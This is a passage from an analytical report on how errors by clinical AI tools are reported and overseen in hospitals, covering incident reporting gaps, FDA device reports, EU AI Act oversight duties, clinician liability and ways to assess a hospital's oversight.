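Suppose an emergency department uses AI to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. One night the tool ranks an image of a collapsed lung as routine. Nobody reads it for four hours, and by then the patient is struggling to breathe. The emergency doctor treats him and files an incident report.

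She knows that the reading was late but may not know that software sets the order of the queue. If she writes "delay in radiology", the hospital's safety team will probably look at staffing. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, says that users may encounter a safety problem caused by AI and associate it with something completely different.

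Even a frontline user who suspects the tool may find nowhere on the reporting form to say so. MedStar's reporting system now lets staff flag an AI problem, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" that won't catch much. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag. It has also opened an inbox for AI problems that aren't safety events, such as a tool that is unreliable or awkward to use.

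The report next has to reach people who understand the software. At Duke, clinicians who know about AI join the review and look for the cause with the people accountable for the tool. In the X-ray case, the reviewers would need the image, the rank the tool gave it and the version of the model that was running that night. If the supplier has since updated the model, the reviewers could run the image again, get the right answer and wrongly conclude that the tool had not been at fault. Nicoleta Economou, who leads Duke's AI governance, says many places have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

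The supplier may then have little reason to hurry. Ratwani says that electronic record makers' contracts typically leave liability with the hospital, and he sees the same happening with AI. The supplier also needs details that only the hospital has. If the report reads only "AI missed collapsed lung", the supplier's engineers can't tell whether the fault lay in the model, a poor image or the connection between the two systems.

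In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. The error with the collapsed lung may not count as a malfunction, because a tool that sorts X-rays will get some wrong even when it works as designed. These duties don't apply if the tool isn't legally a device, which is what the MHRA decided about many scribes in Britain.

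Even if the report gets this far, the doctor may never hear back. *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents*, a study of an incident reporting system, cites several publications that give lack of direct feedback as a reason for under-reporting. If she hears nothing about the X-ray, she may not fill in a form next time.

A case from Pennsylvania shows how well reporting can work when the fault is easy to test. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse who noticed at about 10 p.m. on a Sunday that her pager was not receiving heart alarms. She sent test pages to her colleagues and found that none of their pagers worked. She assigned a nurse to watch the monitor and called the supervisor. The whole hospital had lost its alarms without anyone noticing, and engineers had restored them by 12:30 a.m. The emergency doctor cannot test the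 X-ray tool this way, and at that hour there may be no engineer who can repair it.

### What patient safety reports contain

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report events that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched these reports for events involving AI and, from a limited sample, found very few in which AI had caused or contributed to the problem. In one type of case, AI misread an image. In another, a new AI program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent result.

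Most of the reports in the sample described AI preventing or detecting a problem, such as a scan finding that a person had missed. In several others, AI correctly predicted that a patient was about to leave their bed, but staff couldn't get there before the patient fell.

This doesn't establish that AI catches more errors than it causes. When AI finds something a radiologist missed, the hospital can report the human error and how it was found, but when both miss it, the report may mention only the radiologist. Taylor points out that analysts can overlook an event if the reporter doesn't write "AI" or name the product, and that a clinician may follow a wrong recommendation without anyone noticing the error until much later. He asks staff to include "artificial intelligence" or "AI", the software's name and the full context in the description.

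### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA keeps its device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 of the reports and a home glucose monitor for 275, together 63 percent of the total. Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent, but their own counts give 82 percent for the top four product types. They warn against concluding that the microbe identifier and the glucose monitor are dangerous, since their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

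The entries leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Both reports classed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, but there was no indication in either case that the monitor was involved. In another case, the company reported an injury after a heart analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result, but later traced the mistake to a human analyst.

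Others have counted the reports differently. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 analysis, found 489 reports about 36 devices, 5.2 percent of the devices it covered. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern broken hardware, or algorithm errors that nobody suspected.

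MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use a device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. Reuters describes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injury in the roughly three years before TruDi's maker added AI in 2021, and has received at least 100 since. But surgeons may have used TruDi far more often in the later period, and lawsuits may have prompted some of the reports. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

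Some faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80 percent. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, since it allowed a 20 percent chance of that. If it gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are clearly wrong, but none of the doctors could tell from a single case. MAUDE also wouldn't show that a triage tool was useless if doctors had quietly stopped looking at it.

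For *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had nevertheless recalled 22 of those 826, more than half of the 43 recalls in the study. Finding nothing in these sources is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe.

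When reports exist, they do seem to indicate real problems. Of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, eight had been recalled. Recalls may have prompted some of the reports, however, because manufacturers issue safety notices to announce corrective action, which may include the recall itself. Among recalled devices, the most common problem was people using the device differently from how its manufacturer expected.

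FDA staff also have to read and understand the reports. According to Reuters, one of the agency's main units for AI devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The US health department says the FDA is still recruiting and holds AI devices to the same standards as other products.

### Why staff don't report

Hospitals fail to record many kinds of harm, including harm unrelated to AI. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) identified cases of harm among Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and asked hospitals whether they had recorded them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports answers from 154 hospitals about 266 events. The hospitals had not recorded 49 percent of the events, and for another 16 percent it was unclear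 whether they had.

That leaves 94 events the hospitals had definitely captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and that they had reported five. A national or state database may therefore hold only a handful of the events that harmed patients, partly because the rules don't require hospitals to report most of them.

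The patients left hospital in October 2018, so recording may have improved since. An earlier inspector general study, published in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86 percent of events, according to TechTarget.

Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and 18 percent were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Both reasons probably apply even more strongly to AI errors. A doctor who deletes a symptom the AI invented from a draft has prevented any harm, and may consider the deletion ordinary editing.

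Blame also discourages reporting. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* ranks "Lack of Recognition and Reporting of Harm Events" fifth and a culture of blame eighth among the ten leading patient safety concerns for 2026. According to HIT Consultant, ECRI believes this culture discourages staff from reporting concerns and near misses. With AI, the person best placed to report an error is often the one who approved it. A doctor who reports a wrong dose in last month's note has to say that she signed the note, and her managers may call the incident human error, as the NHS did in London.

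A doctor can correct a drug name in a draft in a few seconds, but filling in a form to report the error may take ten minutes that the doctor doesn't have. An AI scribe may make several small errors in one consultation, and few clinicians will fill in a long form for each one.

Managers should therefore be careful about treating a rise in reports as bad news. When patient safety reports in Pennsylvania rose by 9.5 percent in 2024, the head of the state's Patient Safety Authority said that healthy reporting goes with a culture that supports safety, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. If ECRI receives twice as many AI reports next year, the tools may have become worse, or more people may have heard of the network.

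### A central scheme or better forms?

The best argument for a central reporting scheme is that AI can repeat one mistake in many places. Suppose an AI scribe confuses two drugs once in every 50,000 notes. A hospital that produces 50,000 notes a year will see this about once and may dismiss it as chance. If 200 such hospitals report their cases to the scheme, its analysts could have 200 examples in a year. They would also see cases from small clinics that have no AI team of their own.

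Drug safety already works somewhat like this. The 2024 article *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* argues for monitoring medical algorithms after approval, the way regulators monitor medicines. Ren and colleagues also favour a unified system, which could pick up warnings now scattered across several databases. An outside body such as ECRI has the further advantage of letting staff report in confidence to someone other than their employer.

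A central scheme with its own form would give clinicians another form to fill in, and its investigators would be far from the patient's record and the hospital's software. Adding AI fields to the existing incident form would send the report to people who can check the record and stop the tool that day. *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a systematic review, identifies the lack of standard terms as a main obstacle to learning from incidents and says that free text is hard to combine across reports. If every hospital used the same fields for the tool, the version and the type of error, a central body could pool their reports without asking anyone to write a second one. ECRI took a similar approach in an earlier system for computer hazards, which used common formats from AHRQ and a standard set of categories, according to eWeek's *ECRI Institute Launches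 Health IT Hazard Reporting System*.

An invented example shows how much an AI field could achieve. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 errors, and users notice a third of them.

| Situation | Errors noticed | Errors reported | Reports that name the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users report 1 in 10, and half the reports name the AI | 333 | 33 | 17 |
| An AI field raises the share naming the AI to 90% | 333 | 33 | 30 |
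| An easier form doubles reporting to 1 in 5 | 333 | 67 | 33 |
| Both changes | 333 | 67 | 60 |

The field is useful, but it would be more useful if the software filled it in. A "report this" button inside the scribe could attach the draft, the time and the model version, so the doctor would only need to add what was wrong. For the X-ray queue, the hospital could add a line to each incident report listing the AI tools involved in the patient's care. The safety team would then know the sorting tool was used, even though the doctor had never heard of it.

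Hospitals would do better to start with these fields and send the results to a central body than to wait for a separate national scheme. ECRI's network is useful in the meantime, especially for staff whose hospital has no AI team or whose supplier doesn't answer.

Neither approach would capture the 667 unnoticed errors in the example. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to regulators every three months on changes in a device's data, performance and conditions of use. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools regularly, as American hospitals already test their prescribing software with a tool from the Leapfrog Group. A regular test like the one Paola Clauser proposes for mammogram software could reveal a bad update to the X-ray tool before a patient had to wait four hours.

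## What the law asks of the person who oversees the tool

ECRI can only invite hospitals to report AI errors, but the European Union's AI Act will require many of them to. The Act, which became law in 2024, also sets out what human oversight of a high-risk AI system must involve. It divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the tool, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. When a nurse or doctor employed by a hospital uses the tool, the hospital is the deployer. MDCG (2025), a group of officials from every member state that coordinates medical device rules, warns against confusing the deployer with the "user", which in EU device law means anyone who uses a device.

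The Act therefore places almost no direct duties on most frontline users. It requires the supplier and the hospital to enable them to oversee the tool. A doctor who runs her own practice may be a deployer herself, and would then have the hospital's duties too.

### The supplier's duties and the hospital's

The European Commission publishes the Act online, article by article. *Article 14* covers the design of the tool. Suppliers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

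- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes these as things overseers should do. Article 14 is weaker, because it only requires the supplier to deliver the system so that overseers "are enabled" to do them. A radiologist who forgets about automation bias doesn't break this rule, and her supplier probably doesn't either if its instructions explained the danger.

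Article 14 also leaves open who the overseers are. A hospital could assign the role to an IT manager who can stop the tool but never sees patients. The nurse who receives the alerts might then have no power under the Act to override one. For one use, identifying people from their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis.

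Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the tool and pass relevant information to the supplier. If it has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using the tool and tell the supplier or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform them immediately.

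This is a stronger arrangement for escalation than most described so far. If a hospital in the EU learned that its X-ray tool was ranking collapsed lungs as routine, it could not just notify the supplier and keep using the tool. But the duty begins only when the hospital has a reason to suspect the tool, and the emergency doctor in the earlier example didn't know that software set the order of the queue.

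Of the terms in Article 26, "support" could be the most useful to tired or new staff, if it meant enough time to check or a senior colleague to ring. But the article doesn't define the word, and it leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A hospital could train its nurses, give them authority to override alerts, and still give each of them too many patients to examine properly.

Two smaller duties can also help people find errors. Hospitals must keep the system's logs for at least six months, where they control them. Investigators could then check what the X-ray tool did last week, but a doctor who discovers a wrong dose a year later may find that the log is gone. Hospitals must also tell patients when a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III helps make decisions about them. The list includes emergency triage but not the reading of scans. Patients sometimes catch errors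 that staff miss, as the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis did, and they are more likely to ask questions if they know that software was involved.

### Which tools, and from when

A clinical tool can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. According to MDCG, this includes AI devices in class IIa and above, but not most devices in class I, the lowest-risk group. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so commercial image readers and sepsis alerts should qualify. The second is to be listed in Annex III, which includes systems for sorting emergency patients.

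That leaves out many of the tools that frontline staff have to check. A scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device, and a doctor may consult a general chatbot whose maker never sold it for medical use. MDCG also excludes devices that hospitals make for their own use, so a European hospital that built its own version of Duke's Sepsis Watch might have no duties to its nurses under Article 26. Toro-Tobon points out that emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores and family doctors often use general-purpose generative AI, and that both are often unregulated.

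The first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Tools put on the market before the relevant date will be exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A private clinic that buys a scan reader in 2027 could use it for years without any duty under Article 26. Tools intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI suppliers update their products often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it gives them a reason to argue that an update is minor.

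These duties could be reduced before they apply. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching parts of the AI Act can be limited for medical devices. The Commission may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make the device rules the primary framework for these products.

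A training duty already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it. Suppliers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level in any individual, so an hour's online course might be enough.

### In America, a tool may escape regulation if the clinician can check it

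EU law requires oversight of tools it treats as dangerous, while American law counts a clinician's ability to check a tool as a reason not to regulate it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decision. It must also let her independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

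FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation of these conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January. The FDA issued the present version on 29 January, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the supplier explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how the supplier developed and tested it, and how well it performed. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA warns against overloading the clinician, so the most important information should come first.

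The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that the bias grows when a decision is urgent because the clinician doesn't have time to consider other information. The FDA therefore doesn't exempt software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary records may go unregulated, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours still counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

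This is how the two systems would probably treat some of the tools discussed in earlier sections:

| Tool | High-risk duties under the EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial mammogram reader | From August 2028 | A device, because it analyses images |
| Commercial sepsis alert | Probably from August 2028 | Probably a device, because the decision is urgent |
| Software that sorts emergency patients | From December 2027 | Probably a device, because the decision is urgent |
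| Chatbot that suggests diagnoses to doctors | From August 2028 if sold for diagnosis | May be exempt if doctors can review the basis |
| Tool that only drafts discharge papers | Probably none | May be exempt if staff can review the basis |

Urgency makes checking harder, as the FDA says, but wrong advice also misled the doctors in the first Lahore trial, who faced no emergency. Showing the basis for a recommendation can even make a wrong answer more convincing, as CORA's citations seem to have done in the dermatology experiment.

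The fourth condition also concerns what the supplier intends and what information it provides. In its guidance, the FDA says that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't generally ask for evidence that clinicians notice wrong recommendations. The maker of an exempt tool also has no duty to report malfunctions to the FDA, as it would for a device. An exemption that assumes clinicians can catch errors therefore removes one way for regulators to learn about the errors clinicians miss.

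The FDA's 2026 guidance is less strict about software that gives one answer instead of a list. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. For a diagnosis, the alternatives must be highly improbable. But the software may omit alternatives that are not improbable, and a doctor who sees only one diagnosis has no list to remind her of the others.

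### Blame for following and blame for overriding

A doctor can get into trouble for following wrong advice or for overriding right advice. The endocrinologist in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example runs both risks, but only rejecting the flag requires extra paperwork and explanation, so accepting it is easier. Some radiologists in the German study of brain scans felt the same legal pressure to follow up a mark they doubted.

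In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised by Johns Hopkins Medicine, Patil and colleagues argue that this expects too much of physicians. Health care organisations want them to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them to work out when it is wrong. In the summary, one doctor complains, "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why." The article cites research in which people considered the physician more liable than the hospital, the supplier or the regulator after AI contributed to a bad outcome. Patil and colleagues want organisations to share the burden by giving doctors checklists and simulated practice with the tools, and by tracking which uses of AI help patients.

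Toro-Tobon and colleagues are more critical of the arrangement itself. If clinicians approve each output, developers can get AI into hospitals sooner and it can still be called safe. The clinician then becomes the final guarantor of a system she didn't build and can't inspect.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) name this problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink draws away legal responsibility as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a partly self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, they note, the Autopilot system handed back control less than a second before impact, but under a fault-based system like Britain's, the driver would probably still be liable.

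English law makes this outcome likely in medicine. A patient who sues the supplier has to identify a defect in the software and prove that it caused the harm, which is slow and expensive. The 1987 product liability statute seems not to cover software sold without hardware, and courts applying it assess a product as it was when supplied, so a later update doesn't count. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence. Her employer will usually pay, but only after a finding that she was at fault. She could try to recover a share from the supplier, but the contract may rule that out.

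Lawton and colleagues predict how courts would apply existing law, rather than report a series of cases that clinicians lost. Lawton also runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, and declares himself "a potential liability sink". The legal analysis is still persuasive because it relies on a patient's lawyer normally choosing the easiest defendant with money, which requires no special hostility towards doctors.

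There is a serious case, though, for holding the doctor responsible. Under NHS England guidance cited by Lawton and colleagues, a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. The doctor can examine the patient and ask what he wants, which the software's developers can't do. The patient also needs somebody who will explain the decision and answer for it. If a doctor could escape blame by pointing to the software, she would have less reason to check its output, and the developers would be no better able to check it for her. Negligence law also requires only that she take reasonable care, not that she always be right.

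Lawton and colleagues accept much of this. They prefer designs in which the clinician makes the final decision using information from the AI, instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. For a patient with diabetes, the AI might predict how each treatment would affect his blood tests and his risk of a heart attack, and he and the clinician would then choose one. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision they understood and had made themselves.

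It's fair to hold a doctor responsible for prescribing a drug without looking at the allergy on the patient's chart, whatever the software recommended, but not for an update that made a scan reader miss more cancers, because she could not have known. Many cases will fall between these two. In the London case, the summariser saved the wrong draft, but the supplier could have designed the software not to file it.

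### What the public thinks of the hospital

Hospitals have their own reasons to keep a doctor involved. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants, on how people react when medical care injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action.

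These reactions were milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. Limited physician review helped less or not at all. If people react the same way in real life, a hospital can't protect its reputation by having a doctor sign whatever the software produces, and managers have a practical reason to allow time for proper checks.

But the experiments measured blame after an injury, so the physician's involvement made people more forgiving even though it hadn't prevented the harm. A hospital could improve its standing by making doctors' involvement more visible, even if they caught no more errors. Less blame for the hospital also doesn't mean less for the doctor, because some of it may move to her, which would be consistent with the liability-sink argument. And people's statements about how they would respond to an imagined injury are a rough guide to what injured patients do.

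### A right to override and the ability to detect

A right to override helps someone who has already noticed a problem. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to start fluids, knew why he thought the order was dangerous. A clear legal right might have saved him an argument, and it might have helped a newer nurse to refuse. Union contracts and professional rules that protect such refusals help for the same reason.

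The freedom to reject an AI's output doesn't help people notice that it is wrong. The radiologists who read mammograms with wrong suggestions and the doctors who reviewed faulty replies to patients had all the freedom that Article 14 would give them, and most of the errors still got through. Physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the unsafe doses, though they had no greater right to refuse.

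Awareness of automation bias is a little more promising, but neither the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments nor the Lahore doctors' training prevented all the errors. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between suppliers and deployers. Article 14 requires suppliers to make awareness possible, while Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention the bias. Yet the hospital, as the deployer, decides how many drafts a doctor must sign in a shift.

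Article 14's most demanding requirement may turn out to be that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could ask the supplier to show that typical users catch the system's typical errors, and ask the hospital to show that its own staff do so on an ordinary shift. The article doesn't explicitly require either. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on how to apply both articles, and could use them to specify what evidence would count. Otherwise, a supplier might satisfy Article 14 with an override button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

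## How to assess whether a hospital's oversight works

A hospital can also satisfy much of the published guidance on AI oversight by producing documents. A prominent American example is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership body of health systems, patient groups, universities and technology companies.

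### What the published guidance asks for

The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospitals to train staff for their roles, covering how to use each tool and its limitations, and to document how they do this. They hope the training will make staff "vigilant" about errors, but they don't ask hospitals to test whether staff find any. They do ask hospitals to test the tools regularly, for example by comparing outputs with known values, but those tests don't show which errors nurses and doctors miss.

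Hospitals should have a process for escalating harm and continuing errors to their leaders and the supplier. They should record near misses in their incident systems and share them confidentially with an outside body. Somebody must be responsible for AI safety problems, but the Joint Commission and CHAI set no response times and don't mention nights or weekends, so a safety lead who works only office hours would meet their guidance.

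They also suggest checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than documentation tools. That is reasonable for a hospital with few staff to spare, but a documentation tool put the false diabetes diagnosis in the London patient's record.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the certification assesses whether an organisation has put sound governance and responsible practices into effect. It doesn't validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first health system to earn the certification.

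Two Joint Commission executives told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that they had avoided being too prescriptive. William Walders, the chief digital and information officer, said they had considered specifying who should sit on a hospital's governance body but dropped the idea because in a small hospital the chief operating officer may also fix the boiler and draw blood. That is a good reason not to require particular job titles, but a hospital should still say who will respond when a nurse reports a dangerous output. In a small hospital, one person could do that job, with someone to cover when that person is off duty.

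How far a written policy counts as proof for the certification depends on what reviewers do on site. Joint Commission's *Responsible Use of Health Data Certification Review Process Guide* (2025), which covers a related certification, lists both a discussion of policies and a "system tracer", in which reviewers follow a process across the organisation. Reviewers who traced an AI error this way could ask a night nurse to show them how she would report it. If they spoke only to the governance committee, they would mostly learn what is in the policy.

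To help hospitals prepare for the certification, CHAI (2026) published eight playbooks in May, based on workshops with more than 150 people who lead work on health AI. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), CHAI's slides for community health centres, summarises the playbooks. It advises centres to define escalation and override paths, open a channel for concerns about AI, and decide in advance when to retire a tool. CHAI calls training on the particular tool a "must have" and general AI literacy "nice to have", which seems the right order for someone who has to recognise that tool's mistakes. CHAI also suggests tracking who has completed the training, but completing a course doesn't show that a person can find an error.

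A more serious weakness of CHAI's risk tool is that its rating for human review doesn't depend on whether reviewers catch errors. The tool rates 11 features of an AI system as low, medium or high risk. One feature is human review, which is rated low risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium if review is optional and high if nobody reviews it. The AI-drafted replies to patients in Biro and colleagues' experiment would be rated low risk on this feature, although the doctors who reviewed them missed two thirds of the faulty ones. Other features, such as how hard the output is to monitor and how much time there is to intervene, could raise the overall rating. But a hospital should treat human review as lowering an AI system's risk only if it has evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

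AHRQ more directly addresses the questions frontline users face. It advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI safety event, create clear routes for reporting and investigating these events, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. It also says training should cover when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene, and that hospitals should compare a tool's performance in use with the supplier's figures. These suggestions are brief and set no standard for how many errors staff should catch or how soon someone should respond.

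The most detailed advice on response is in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). It recommends that every tool have named people accountable for it, including one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology. It also advises hospitals to reassign these duties when people change jobs, and to plan how to pause a tool and how staff will work without it. The advice comes from a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, so it reflects experience more than measured results. One of the three authors runs AI governance at Duke Health.

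Joyce and colleagues treat human review as one safeguard among several, and warn that automation bias can defeat it. They also tell hospitals to check whether their safeguards work as expected once a tool is in use. For human review, that would mean measuring how many errors reviewers catch, though they don't explain how.

| | Detection | Escalation | Response | Evidence it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
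| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Training for each role | A process for reporting errors | A designated person for AI safety | Tests of the tool, but not of its users |
| CHAI slides | Training for each use | Escalation and override paths | Feedback on incident reports, criteria for retiring tools | Records of completed training |
| AHRQ | Training on when to question a tool | A way to flag outputs | A route for investigations | Performance compared with the supplier's figures |
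| Joyce and colleagues | Human review, with measures against passive acceptance | Routes to AI governance and senior leaders | Named owners, a plan to pause the tool | A check on whether safeguards work |

None of these sources defines levels that an outsider could use to grade a hospital's oversight. Walders says organisations anywhere "on the spectrum of maturity" can adopt the certification, and CHAI gives examples of how AI policies develop as an organisation matures. CHAI also points health centres to the Analytics Maturity Assessment Model from HIMSS, a health technology association, but lists it as a resource for managing data. A hospital could have excellent data and a mature policy but no one for night staff to call when they suspect an AI error.

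### Twelve studies and no reported mechanism

Hospitals may put more effort into oversight before a tool's launch than after it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

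Yesil concludes from a review of studies that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". This doesn't follow, because a paper about a sepsis model may report the model's accuracy in detail without mentioning the committee that meets every month to discuss it. Duke Health, for one, has a formal process in which experts review safety events that staff flag as involving AI. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal.

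None of the 12 studies reported a mechanism, but even if they were a random sample and had reported everything, about a fifth of all deployments could have one. The result is still concerning, because a hospital that had measured how well its clinicians oversee a tool would probably have wanted to publish its findings. An assessor should therefore ask to see the mechanism working, and not assume that a hospital has none because it hasn't reported one.

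### Asking the people who use the tool

The easiest test is to ask frontline users how they would spot an error by the tool, what they would do next and who would respond. The assessor should speak to several users separately, including night staff, agency staff and someone in their first week. Managers and the doctor who championed the tool usually know the right answers, but they are seldom on the ward at night. Joyce and colleagues advise keeping the team that oversees a tool separate from the team that introduced it, and the assessor should also be independent of the team that introduced it.

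Healthcare Dive reports that many clinicians say they don't know their organisation's AI policies. Even people who lead work on AI can disagree about who is responsible. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups in 2025 with 19 clinicians, developers, administrators and patient advocates at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Participants were split on whether the clinician should be fully responsible for errors in care caused by AI. They also said there was too little systematic governance of how hospitals audit and use the tools.

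A few interviews can reveal a common problem. If three in ten users don't know whom to call, five interviews with randomly chosen users have a 17 percent chance of missing all of them, and ten have a 3 percent chance. But interviews with day staff don't show whether the night shift has the same problem, so the assessor should interview people from both shifts.

Asking users to describe the last mistake they saw the AI make is better than asking whether they check its output, because the second question invites a yes and the first is harder to answer by repeating policy. A user who can't recall a mistake after months with the tool may not have been looking closely, but the tool may also be very good, so the assessor should find out what errors it is known to make.

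The next step is to check the answers against what happens in practice. An assessor could use the six criteria below for most tools. The example answers are for software that drafts discharge summaries.

| Criterion | A good answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A known error pattern | "It keeps listing drugs that we've stopped." | Compare it with incident reports and past audits |
| A stated next step | "I correct the draft, then report it from this menu." | Ask her to do it on the ward computer |
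| A named responder at all hours | "The duty manager, on this number." | Ring the number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
| A fallback without the tool | "We use the old template." | Ask a new doctor to find the template and fill it in |
| Authority to switch the tool off | "The duty manager can do it." | Ask the duty manager to show how, in a test system |
| Feedback to the reporter | "They told me the supplier had fixed it." | Follow several recent reports from sender to reply |

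The responder should usually be a role on a rota, since a named individual may be on leave. The person on duty also needs to know what to do when called, because a manager who can switch off a tool but doesn't know when to do so may wait until morning to ask. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before a tool goes live, which would give her criteria for that decision.

The fallback matters because switching off a tool also has risks. A hospital might need to arrange a second human reading before it stops using a tool like the one that helped trainees find aneurysms.

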